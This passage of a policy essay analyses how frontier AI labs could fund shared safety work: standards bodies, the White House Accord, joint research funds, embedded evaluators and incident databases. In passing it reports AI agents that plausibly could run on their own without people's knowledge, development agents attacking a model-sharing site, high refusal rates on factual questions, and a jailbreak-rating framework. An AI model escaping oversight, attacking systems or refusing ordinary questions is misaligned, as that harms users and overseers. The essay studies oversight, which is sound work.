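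INPO also seems to have needed the government regulator behind it. The political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO spent years pressing the owner of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to improve, with little success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the top executives soon left.

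American nuclear safety improved a great deal after 1979, but regulation changed at the same time, and every operator belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare. Utilities in the 1980s also mostly had local monopolies, so they could show one another their failures without losing customers, and their rivalry weight was close to zero. An AI lab that reveals a weak safety record to four competitors takes a bigger risk. Labs could most easily copy INPO's link between a private rating and someone else's decision, such as an insurer's premium or a large customer's choice of supplier.

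### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own AI standards body. They had discussed one before Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for joint testing and auditing in September 2026, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. The body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

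Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI that would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The founders haven't said what it could do to a company that breaks its rules, or settled who else will belong. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

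The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokerage firms. It can fine brokers or bar them from the industry because federal law requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to belong. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals.

The labs also wanted federal oversight, but Stan reports that the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Without that oversight, the Standards Authority would lack two of FINRA's advantages. A lab it expelled could keep selling models, and the Authority would not have the government supervision that has given FINRA some protection from antitrust suits.

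Antitrust law still treats standards bodies fairly leniently. Hovenkamp says about 600 private ones operate in the US, and courts nearly always approve reasonable procedures. Members may even agree not to use or deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. To win a case, the company behind that product would have to show that the body discriminated against it, or that the scheme as a whole was plainly anticompetitive and unreasonable. Hovenkamp takes this legal test from a case about commercial refrigerators.

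The 1993 Act can also limit a standards body's damages. To qualify, the body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process and a right of appeal. The protection does not extend to the companies taking part, so the three founders would still face triple damages for their own conduct.

If insurers, customers and governments ignore the Standards Authority's certificate, losing it is no punishment, and the Authority may end up like Responsible Care in its early years. But if they all insist on the certificate, expulsion could ruin a lab, and a court will look much harder at how the Authority reached its decision. The founders should therefore set up an independent tribunal at the start, before the certificate is worth much. A research fund could share that tribunal, but should keep its money and membership separate from the Authority's, so that a lab doesn't fail a safety test because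 it paid its dues late.

### The White House Accord

The government has applied some pressure without taking a formal role. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) The Accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to several at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates:

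| By the end of | What each company should have |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | Its own staff group watching over the safety of its models, an outside auditor under contract, and a public schedule for adding technical safeguards |
| January 2027 | A basic in-house standard for those safeguards and, if possible, a compliance review by a committee of independent directors |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor has no set date to finish. The companies may also have to choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify any. The labs could use each audit contract to require the auditor to seek certification later.

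The Accord could still help a voluntary group. It gives six companies the same public deadlines, so journalists and rivals will notice if one misses them. It has also brought in Meta, whose chief executive opposed the standards body. But the nuclear operators knew that a regulator could close their plants, and the Accord has no such threat behind it. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the signing to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

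The Accord probably doesn't protect the labs from antitrust suits either. Felstead says a company obeying a legal requirement to pause would not break antitrust law, but a voluntary pledge is not a legal requirement. He mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act as a route that might suit the administration better. It lets the president arrange voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and companies that carry them out may have a defence against antitrust claims.

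### Who writes the rules

Critics fear that the leading labs will write rules their smaller competitors can't meet. In October the Trump administration called the labs' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

This could happen without any bad intent. An audit that costs 5 units takes 5% of the safety budget of one of the five labs, but half the budget of a start-up with 10 units. A standard might also require developers to monitor their users, or to withdraw a model after an accident. A company that runs its models on its own servers can do this, but a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can't comply however much it spends.

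Companies can also use safety standards to exclude rivals on purpose. Hovenkamp describes how makers of steel electrical conduit kept plastic conduit out of a fire-safety code that many local governments followed. The steel companies packed the 1980 meeting of the association that set the code with new members who had instructions to vote against plastic, and won by 394 votes to 390. In another case, competitors used false statements to get a standards body to disapprove a rival's valve.

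A dangerous model can hurt everyone, whatever the size of the company that made it. Safety is a weakest-link good, so exempting small developers would leave a gap in everyone's protection. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so treating such models more strictly isn't proof of bias. Excluded companies can also sue, as the plastic-conduit maker and the valve maker did, and both won at the Supreme Court.

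But those cases took years, a very long time for an AI start-up. A standards body can do more to prevent the problem through its voting rules. It could give small developers, open-weight developers and outside experts enough seats that the founders can't pass a rule alone. It could also charge for audits in proportion to revenue, and base its standards on what a model can do in tests, so that developers can meet them in whatever way suits their products. The founders will find these concessions easiest to make before launch, while they still need other companies to join.

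## Judging the joint research funds that exist

AI labs already pay into two joint funds for safety research: the AI Safety Fund, run by the Frontier Model Forum, and the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Together the funds have raised a little under $50 million since 2023, some of it from governments and philanthropists. Neither has published a rule for what happens when a lab stops giving.

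### What Forum members pay

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and a board of their representatives oversees it. The money pays for staff, working groups and published guidance on testing models and reducing their risks. Anyone can read the guidance, including labs that pay nothing. The members also exchange information about threats under an agreement they signed in 2025.

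The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page set three conditions for joining in 2024:

- The company can build frontier models, or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year.
- It has published guidelines for assessing and reducing risks, supports outside safety research, and has a review process that can delay or stop a release.
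- It will take part in the Forum's work and support it financially for at least three years.

The three-year commitment is sensible because it stops members from resetting their contributions every year. But the Forum hasn't published how much a member has to pay, or what it would do if one left early.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* puts operating revenue at $2 million in fiscal 2024 and $3 million in fiscal 2025. In those two years, 55% to 61% of spending went to programmes and 35% to 42% to administration. The Forum's tax filing for the year to June 2024, available on the data site Siviq, covers a period when the Forum had only just begun hiring. That year the Forum collected $2 million in dues and spent $1.03 million, with about a fifth going to legal fees and none to research grants.

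These figures suggest that every member pays the same. Each voting member appoints one director, and the filing lists directors from four companies, which would make the dues $500,000 each. The later annual report lists six companies on the board and revenue of $3 million, or again $500,000 each. At the end of June 2024, the Forum was also waiting for a payment of exactly $500,000. The Forum doesn't publish its fees, so this is an inference, but it is hard to find another simple rule that fits both years.

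These six companies can easily accept a flat fee of that size, though it would keep out most start-ups. It is also very low for an industry consortium. SEMATECH charged each member at least $1 million a year in the late 1980s. The Forum's dues can pay for meetings and reports, but not for much research.

### The AI Safety Fund

Research money goes through a separate fund, the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's four founders set it up in October 2023 with three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page gives the fund's size as more than $10 million, and the annual report gives $12 million. Amazon and Meta aren't among the donors.

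The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund at first. The Forum announced the first round of grants in April 2024 in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. Meridian approached researchers directly instead of holding an open competition, limited grants to research on models that companies had already released, and promised to make the results public. Twelve recipients shared $4 million.

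Open calls followed in late 2024 and drew more than 100 proposals. Eleven won grants totaling over $5.2 million. The Forum made the awards about a year later, in November 2025, and named the winners that December in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research, for example, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and a University of Toronto team is studying how sanctions work among AI agents. The fund has also paid for test questions about dangerous biology.

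In June 2025, between the calls and the awards, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum then took over the fund. This weakened the fund's independence, because a body whose board represents the labs now manages grants for research that may embarrass them. Nothing suggests that the Forum has favoured its members, but the Health Effects Institute's experience with car makers and regulators suggests that independence is worth protecting.

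The two rounds add up to about $9.2 million. If the fund raised $12 million, at most $2.8 million is left before running costs. If it raised only slightly more than $10 million, it is nearly empty. The Forum plans to spend the remainder on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

The donors don't appear to have added money to the fund. In August 2026 its page still listed the same donors and the same two rounds, with no mention of new money. The Frontier Model Forum posted no news about the fund between December 2025 and June 2026.

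The Forum also has not said how much each lab gave. If the four labs had paid the whole $12 million, they would have given an average of $3 million each, or about $1 million a year up to late 2026. The philanthropists paid part of it, so the true average is lower.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. That was a large sum for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year. (Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend.)

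In February 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and several other funders joined, and the total rose to £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives OpenAI's share as £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, but doesn't give Microsoft's. The amounts from Anthropic and Amazon aren't public either.

The first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute chose 101 applicants to submit full proposals and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then picked 60 winners. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and some also include computing power.

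According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, the company's gift, worth $7.5 million at the exchange rate of the time, did not influence the selection and went towards projects that reviewers had already vetted. If the 60 grants used the full £27 million, they averaged £450,000, so OpenAI's money would have paid for about 12 of them. A late donor can see what its contribution will buy much more easily than the first donor can.

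Google and Meta aren't on the project's list of funders. They can read whatever the grantees publish, so for this fund they are in the same position as the fifth lab in the running example. But Google helped pay for the AI Safety Fund, and both companies may support safety research in other ways.

When the UK AI Security Institute announced the 60 grants in February, it said applications for another round would open in the summer, and it repeated this in March in *Our priority research areas*. By August, its page *The Alignment Project* said a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. The page gives no reason for the change.

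A university team that wins a two-year grant and hires staff needs to know early whether it can apply for more. The labs' fund should therefore announce its second budget before it spends the first, or tell applicants that there will be only one round.

### The sums beside the labs' own spending

No lab appears to publish its safety spending in dollars. The closest figure is Anthropic's estimate that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research and development led by AI systems took about 12%.

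The estimate covers one company for about a week, leaves out salaries, and depends on what Anthropic counts as safety. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it would expect such figures to shift if companies coordinated to slow down. Even so, 6% of every $1 billion that a lab spends on research computing is $60 million, more than both joint funds have raised from all their donors.

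Capital spending is larger still. Anthropic rents much of its computing power, so the closest equivalent is what it has committed to spend on computing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts these commitments at roughly $800 billion, based on the company's filing for its public share offering. They presumably run over many years.

| | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Forum revenue, fiscal 2025 | $3 million |
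| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million |
| AI Safety Fund, all donors since 2023 | $10–12 million |
| Alignment Project, all donors | $36 million |
| Anthropic's cash, October 2026 | $131 billion |
| Anthropic's computing commitments | $800 billion |

At 4% interest, Anthropic's cash alone would earn the total of both funds in less than four days. The labs could easily have afforded to give more, so they gave little by choice.

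The funds are small even compared with charitable grants. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a single safety non-profit, runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). That is about as much as the whole Alignment Project. Stan also reports that the next wave of this philanthropic money depends on two AI companies listing on the stock market. A fall in AI share prices could therefore shrink donations and lab contributions at the same time, which is a risk for any organiser who expects donors to make up for the labs.

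The right size for a joint fund depends on how many good projects it could support, which these comparisons don't measure. The Alignment Project shortlisted 41 proposals that it didn't fund. At the average grant of £450,000, they would have cost about £18 million, or £3 million for each of the Forum's six members. That is a rough estimate of how much more money the Alignment Project could have used, and it may be too high, because reviewers probably rejected some of the proposals on merit.

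### Scoring the funds on their rules

The table scores the Forum's dues and the two research funds on six features from the earlier sections. A feature gets one point if it is clearly present and half a point if it is partly present. "None" means the organisers haven't published such a rule, though their private contracts may contain one.

| | Forum dues | AI Safety Fund | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
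| Threshold before the scheme starts | None | None | None |
| Refund if it falls short | None | None | None |
| Visible shares | None, though the totals fit equal dues | None: donors' names only | Half: OpenAI's £5.6 million |
| Sanction for not paying | None | None | None |
| Renewal | Yes: at least three years of support | None: no new money announced | None: no similar round likely in 2026 |
| Outside money | None: members pay for everything | Yes: philanthropists | Yes: governments and philanthropists |
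| Score out of 6 | 1 | 1 | 1½ |

The low scores on thresholds and refunds don't matter much. Unlike the test facility, a fund that makes 60 separate grants can make 40 if it raises less, and each of the 40 will be just as useful. Promising a refund would have complicated the funds for little benefit.

Hiding how much each lab gave is a more serious fault, because conditional cooperators need to know what the others gave. OpenAI is the only lab whose amount is public, and both the company and the UK AI Security Institute announced it. Microsoft joined at the same time and got a similar mention in the government's press release without revealing its amount. If a company can get most of the credit by appearing on a list of supporters, it has little reason to give more than the minimum needed to be listed. The funds would lose no money by publishing the amounts, unless a donor refused to give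 on those terms.

The other weakness is that the two funds that pay for outside research have no regular income. The Forum can rely on dues for years at a time, but spends them mostly on its own staff and meetings. It would be simple to use dues to pay for outside research too. If each of the six members added $2 million a year to its dues for three years, the Forum would have $36 million for grants, as much as the Alignment Project has raised from all its donors.

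Sanctions would also be easier to add to dues than to gifts, because a company that hasn't promised to pay can't default. The Forum could begin by publishing how it would respond to a missed payment. Suspending the member's vote on the board would be an obvious first penalty and would carry little legal risk.

### Free riding or a preference for in-house research

The labs may give little to joint funds because they prefer to do the research themselves, even though small gifts look like free riding. OpenAI argues that labs are best placed to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders are valuable for exploratory and theoretical ideas that may not suit any company's plans. It also wants outside research as insurance in case today's main methods stop working. On this view, a lab could give very little to a joint fund and still spend heavily on safety.

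The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a company explaining its own gift, and a lab that wanted others to pay could make the same argument. The company also doesn't say how much outside research would be enough.

A lab's gifts to a joint fund don't show on their own whether the lab is free riding. Suppose each dollar in the fund returns $0.40 to every lab, and each dollar a lab spends on its own published research returns the same $0.40 to every lab plus another $0.70 to the lab itself. A lab that cares only about its own earnings will put its money into its own research, where it gets back $1.10 per dollar, and give nothing to the fund. Its rivals will benefit as much as if it had given the money to the fund. If a second such lab gets no extra return from its own research, it will spend nothing on either. Both labs give nothing to the fund, but only the second is free riding.

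To tell them apart, an observer would need to know how much each lab spends on safety in total, how much of the resulting work it publishes, and whether its spending changes when other labs give more. Almost none of this is public. Anthropic's 6% is partial evidence of its total spending, but not of how much it publishes or how it responds to other labs' giving.

Philanthropists or governments paid into both funds from the beginning, so nobody can tell whether outside money drew the labs in or replaced what they would have given. Most of the amounts are secret, so nobody can check whether OpenAI joined the Alignment Project in response to Anthropic's gift or for unrelated reasons. Labs may also have discussed other schemes that failed before anyone announced them, and a designer would learn more about free riding from those failures than from the two funds that got started.

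The organiser of a new fund could find out more by having an outside accountant collect each lab's safety spending in confidence and report only the total and the range. The organiser could then let every lab choose between paying cash and doing research of equal value from an agreed list, with the results open to all. A lab that prefers to work in-house should accept the second option, and one that turns down both is probably hoping that the others will pay.

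## Paying for shared evaluations

Five labs that agree to share evaluations could be paying for any of three things: a test that anyone can download and run, a private test whose questions stay secret so that nobody can train a model on them, or evaluators who spend months inside one lab. Only the first is a pure public good, so one payment rule won't suit all three.

### Open tests, private tests and people's time

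Inspect, a software package for running evaluations, is the clearest case of an open good. The UK AI Security Institute released it in 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it, and independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have adopted it. British taxpayers fund it, and no lab has to contribute. Such software keeps its value however many people use it, but a published set of test questions loses value because the questions end up in training data.

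The Virology Capabilities Test is a private evaluation whose questions are available only to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes it as 322 questions, some with photographs and micrographs, that check whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. The non-profit SecureBio built it with support from the AI Safety Fund.

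Keeping a test's questions secret makes it easy to restrict who can use the test, but each new holder of the questions makes a leak more likely. If each holder independently has a 5% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of a leak that year rises from 5% with one holder to about 64% with 20. MLCommons, an industry consortium, limits this risk in AILuminate, its test of how chatbots respond to hazardous requests, by keeping about half of the 24,000 prompts hidden for official scoring. The other half are for practice.

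Private tests also become less useful over time, even if their questions never leak. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on virology questions matched to their own specialities. Once most new models score that well, the test is little help in telling which of them is more dangerous, and somebody has to pay for harder questions.

An evaluator's time is a private good, since a person who spends October at Anthropic can't spend it at OpenAI, but the report that person publishes is a public good. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one such report, based on access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. That report concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own, on a small scale, without people's knowledge. All four companies could learn from this finding, and so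 could a company that had given METR nothing.

METR is funded mostly by donations. It takes no money from AI companies or from donors acting for employees of frontier labs, so the labs could not have shared its costs directly. It does accept free use of AI companies' models. The UK institute is among its funders, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project have raised together since 2023.

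Governments also provide evaluators. In late 2024 the US and UK AI Safety Institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release.

| | Who pays | Budget | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | UK taxpayers | About £66 million a year for the whole UK institute | Anyone |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, whose company members pay dues | No separate figure | Anyone can read the grades; MLCommons holds the hidden prompts |
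| Virology Capabilities Test | The AI Safety Fund | The Forum's announcement gives no figure | Safety teams, regulators and academics |
| US government testing | US taxpayers | Up to $10 million for the US institute in 2024 | The tested lab; the public sees a summary |
| METR | Donors other than labs | $71 million in new commitments | The host lab; the public sees a report |

### Two labs test each other

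In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models, and they published their results on the same day in August. Each gave the other access to its models with some safeguards relaxed, and each ran tests it had developed for its own use. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Neither company published what the work cost.

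Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, while o3 behaved at least as well as Claude on most tests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions in its factual accuracy tests. Its own o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made more mistakes. The Claude models also did worse than o3 and o4-mini against some jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards.

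The exchange was partly protected from the companies' other disputes. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, accusing it of breaking the terms of service, but said it would keep access open for safety testing. Even so, neither company appears to have published results from a second exchange.

Suppose that testing a partner's model costs a lab 10 units and is worth 16 to the partner. If both labs do it every year, each gains 6 a year. A lab that skips its test saves 10 once, then loses 6 a year because the partner stops too, so the exchange lasts only if the chance of another round is at least 62.5%. The five-lab pot needed only 37.5%, so on the arithmetic alone the pair has no advantage.

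When two labs test each other, each can believably threaten to stop if the other does. A lab that keeps testing a partner who has quit spends 10 and gets nothing, so it will stop, and no third lab suffers when it does. The same threat isn't believable when five labs pay into a pot, because if one stops paying, the other four still do better by carrying on than by giving up, and the defaulter knows it. A lab in an exchange also knows exactly what it received from its partner, whereas a shortfall in a pot may be hard to trace.

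In a smaller group, each lab also depends on fewer promises. If each lab independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance of a broken promise is 10% with one partner and 34% with four. This fits the weakest-link experiment, in which fixed pairs mostly reached the best outcome and large groups didn't.

The cost of exchanges rises quickly as more labs join, though. If five labs all test one another, they need 20 tests a year, which would cost 200 units at 10 each. A shared evaluator that tested each lab once a year at the same price would cost 50 and would judge all five by the same method. Exchanges are better suited to trying out new tests that a shared evaluator could later take over.

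### Anthropic's offer and what its rivals matched

Testing a finished model misses problems that occur during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents that were still in development attacked the model-sharing site.

In September 2026 Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to hosting "embedded" evaluators, outsiders with about the same access as an employee. He made the commitment unilaterally and called on governments to require other frontier companies to match it. In a public goods game, this corresponds to contributing first and asking for a sanction on players who don't follow.

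Rivals quickly followed, at least in public statements. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to posts on the subject by Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Altman promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving METR such access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplied six people with equipment and workspace. A month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its own assessors.

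OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Its staff get six weeks with a handful of models and selected internal tests, and OpenAI decides whether they can see more. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, with six people at OpenAI for four months. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

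This partial match looks like typical conditional cooperation, but one case can't establish that, and OpenAI may not have been matching Anthropic at all. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the company presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Labs can easily shrink a pledge of "access" because nobody has defined the unit. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* has a usable definition, which requires continuous assessment, a detailed report at least every quarter, and coverage of a lab's agent monitoring, its security controls on agents and the alignment of its models. Labs could compare their offers against that list.

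Rivalry limits what a lab lets outside evaluators publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators state their main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The published conclusions are a public good, but other researchers can't check them against the redacted evidence.

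Transluce has agreed to similar redactions and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It can say whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full text. A joint fund could also ask that a second evaluator or a government institute read the unredacted version.

### A rating scale that costs almost nothing

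Labs can also share a standard instead of a test. In November 2026 the Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* lists four scores:

- how much capability the jailbreak adds
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks
- how easily an attacker can use it
- how easily an attacker can discover it

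Combining the scores helps a security team decide which jailbreak to fix first.

Developing the method mainly took the time of experts at member companies. Once it exists, a lab has little to gain by not using it, because sharing a scale makes other labs' findings easier to interpret. Adopting it is therefore more like agreeing which side of the road to drive on than paying into a shared pot. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI supplied statements of support, but the Forum's other member, Meta, did not.

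A lab will be tempted to give a low score when it rates a jailbreak of its own model. The Forum plans to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings, and is taking public comments until 21 December. The test should include assessors with no ties to the lab whose model they are rating.

### Who pays the evaluator

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money if either existed. Accenture is the largest corporate user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

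The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published the same day as the Accenture deal, gives a good test of independence. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the lab, no payment that depends on their findings, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's money, but it seems to fail the first condition because it has a valuable relationship with Anthropic to protect.

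Lab funding can compromise a test as well as a tester. OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, and got access to most of the questions and answers. Many people learned this only after OpenAI had announced a record score on it. FrontierMath measures mathematical ability, not safety, but a lab that paid for a secret safety test on the same terms would have most of the questions and answers to that test. Outside grants might not have to be large. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $70,000 grant for FrontierMath from Coefficient Giving in March 2025.

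In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that each leading company pay about 0.05% of its capital spending on AI into a common fund. At 2025 spending levels, that would be between $10 million and $50 million per company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them between labs.

Labs can afford this. If the levy covered Anthropic's computing commitments instead of its capital spending, 0.05% would come to about $400 million, spread over the life of the contracts. But a pool makes assessors depend on all the labs together instead of on one. If the labs can cut the levy after a year of harsh assessments, an assessor has reason to go easy on all of them. The rate therefore needs to be fixed for several years, and the labs shouldn't hold a majority on the board that spends the money.

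Under **blind allocation**, neither the lab nor the evaluator chooses the other. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

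The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution auditors are also easier to swap than AI evaluators. Only a few groups can evaluate AI models, they specialise in different risks, and a lab will insist on vetting people who can see its unreleased models, as OpenAI does with Transluce's staff. A fund could choose an evaluator at random from two or three qualified groups and let the lab reject one only for a stated security reason.

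**Public money.** A government institute doesn't need a lab's fees, and it can test for dangers that involve classified knowledge, such as help with weapons. But its budget and priorities change with elections, and government pay makes it hard to recruit. *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, favoured federal support for independent auditors as well as government testing. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, argues for licensing private verifiers instead, because many of the necessary tests don't exist yet and a competitive market would develop them faster. A government institute can also have financial ties to a lab it tests. The UK institute tests OpenAI's models and accepted the company's gift to the Alignment Project, though that money pays for research grants.

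Philanthropic funders can also have ties to the labs. Holden Karnofsky, a former head of Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to its president. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article, found no evidence that his job at Anthropic had directly influenced grants, but also no safeguard that would rule out such influence.

None of these arrangements solves the problem of access. METR takes no money from Anthropic but still needs its permission to enter the building. Even if an evaluator's funding is independent, a lab can punish it for criticism by not inviting it back, which is probably easier than cutting off a grant. Amodei now wants a law that would require embedded evaluators, among other things. Until there is one, a fund can at least write access to each host lab into a multi-year contract and publish any refusal.

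### A payment rule for each kind

Open software and published tests have the ordinary free-rider problem. I would use public money for the core, as Britain does with Inspect, and ask the labs for multi-year dues to cover maintenance. If maintaining a test suite costs 10 units a year, each of the five labs owes 2, which is too little to be worth a dispute. The dues would also provide some continued funding if a government lost interest. Labs could contribute code in place of part of their dues, provided the maintainers decide what it is worth.

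The fund can charge an annual fee for private tests because it controls who gets tested. One body should hold the official questions and run them for every lab, and no paying lab should see them. The fee has to cover scoring and new questions each year. If a lab hasn't paid, the body should still test its model, because the model might be dangerous. It should publish the overall result but withhold the detailed diagnosis that would help the lab fix the model. Small developers should get the test free or nearly free.

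Embedded evaluators cost more, and most of that cost comes from work at one lab. That lab should pay for it, as a company pays for its own audit. If evaluating a lab takes 8 units of staff time, the lab puts 8 units into the pool, and the fund hires and assigns the evaluators. No lab pays for its rivals' evaluations, so there is little free riding. Work that a lab's own researchers mainly want, such as Goodfire's at OpenAI, can stay an ordinary contract, as long as nobody calls it independent.

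METR's rules would probably stop it from accepting pooled lab money, and pressing METR to change them would be a mistake. The fund can pay other evaluators while donors keep supporting METR, so that there is at least one evaluator the labs can't defund.

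## Paying for and reporting to incident databases

An incident database needs money to pay its staff and reports from the labs about what went wrong. The money is easier to provide. If a database costs 5 units a year, each of the five labs owes 1. Reporting an incident can cost a lab much more, because it may lose customers or face a lawsuit, while its rivals learn to avoid the same mistake.

### What a report costs the lab that files it

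Suppose a report costs its lab 10 units and is worth 4 to each of the five labs. The lab that files it also benefits because the database's staff may spot a cause it missed. The five labs together gain a net 10 units, but the reporting lab loses 6. This is the five-lab game again, with a marginal return of 0.4. If each lab has one incident a year and they all report, each ends up 10 units better off. A lab that doesn't report while the other four do gains 16.

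Repetition helps less with reporting incidents than with paying for the database. The other labs can see a missing payment, but they may never learn that there was an incident to report. A lab that files nothing for a year may have had no incidents or may have hidden them. The database therefore has to make reports less burdensome to file.

Suppose the 10 units are made up of 1 for writing the report, 5 for lost customers and 4 for legal penalties. Confidentiality removes the 5, and immunity removes the 4.

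| Protection | Cost to the reporting lab | Its gain after the 4 it gets back | Gain to all five labs |
|---|---|---|---|
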